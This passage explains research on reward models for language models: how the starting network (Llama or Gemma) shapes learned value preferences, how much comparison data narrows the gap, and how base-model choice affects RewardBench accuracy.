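More data can therefore remove a starting bias, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons for one pair of networks, and that wasn't enough for the other pair. Llama- and Gemma-based models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. Those developers used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its biases.

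The narrowing gap between Llama and Gemma suggests that too little data explains part of their disagreement. Longer training could instead explain the narrowing, because every run went through its data twice, so larger samples meant more training steps. But with Skywork, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, when the models had seen roughly two thirds of the comparisons once. The rest of the training, including a full second pass, changed little, which fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that repeating the same comparisons doesn't help.

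Missing coverage could explain the remaining gaps. Preference data sets consist mostly of full answers to ordinary requests, so they probably contain few comparisons of one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world. To test this, researchers could ask people to compare answers such as "Love" and "Freedom", add the results to the training data, and see whether the gaps close. Christian and colleagues didn't try this. If it worked, the models would agree on how often the people in the sample choose each word, though a different group of people might choose differently.

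Each retraining run used a single fixed seed, so the results don't show how much two Llama-based models would differ from each other. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Llama–Gemma difference, because the audit and the word probabilities point in the same direction, but the exact number of comparisons needed is much less certain. The training method also kept the original parameters fixed and learned a limited correction to them. Training all the parameters might remove more of the bias, or remove it sooner.

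The starting network affects accuracy as well as values. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same small preference data and tested them on RewardBench. Replacing Llama with the best model of similar size improved the result by 3 to 14 percent. Earlier training stages also mattered, since a reward model scored 72.9 when it started from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 84.2 when it started from a version with additional training on example responses. Developers can detect such differences with a benchmark because it has an answer key, but there is no answer key for whether a model should prefer "Love" or "Freedom", and a model with either preference can score high on the benchmark.
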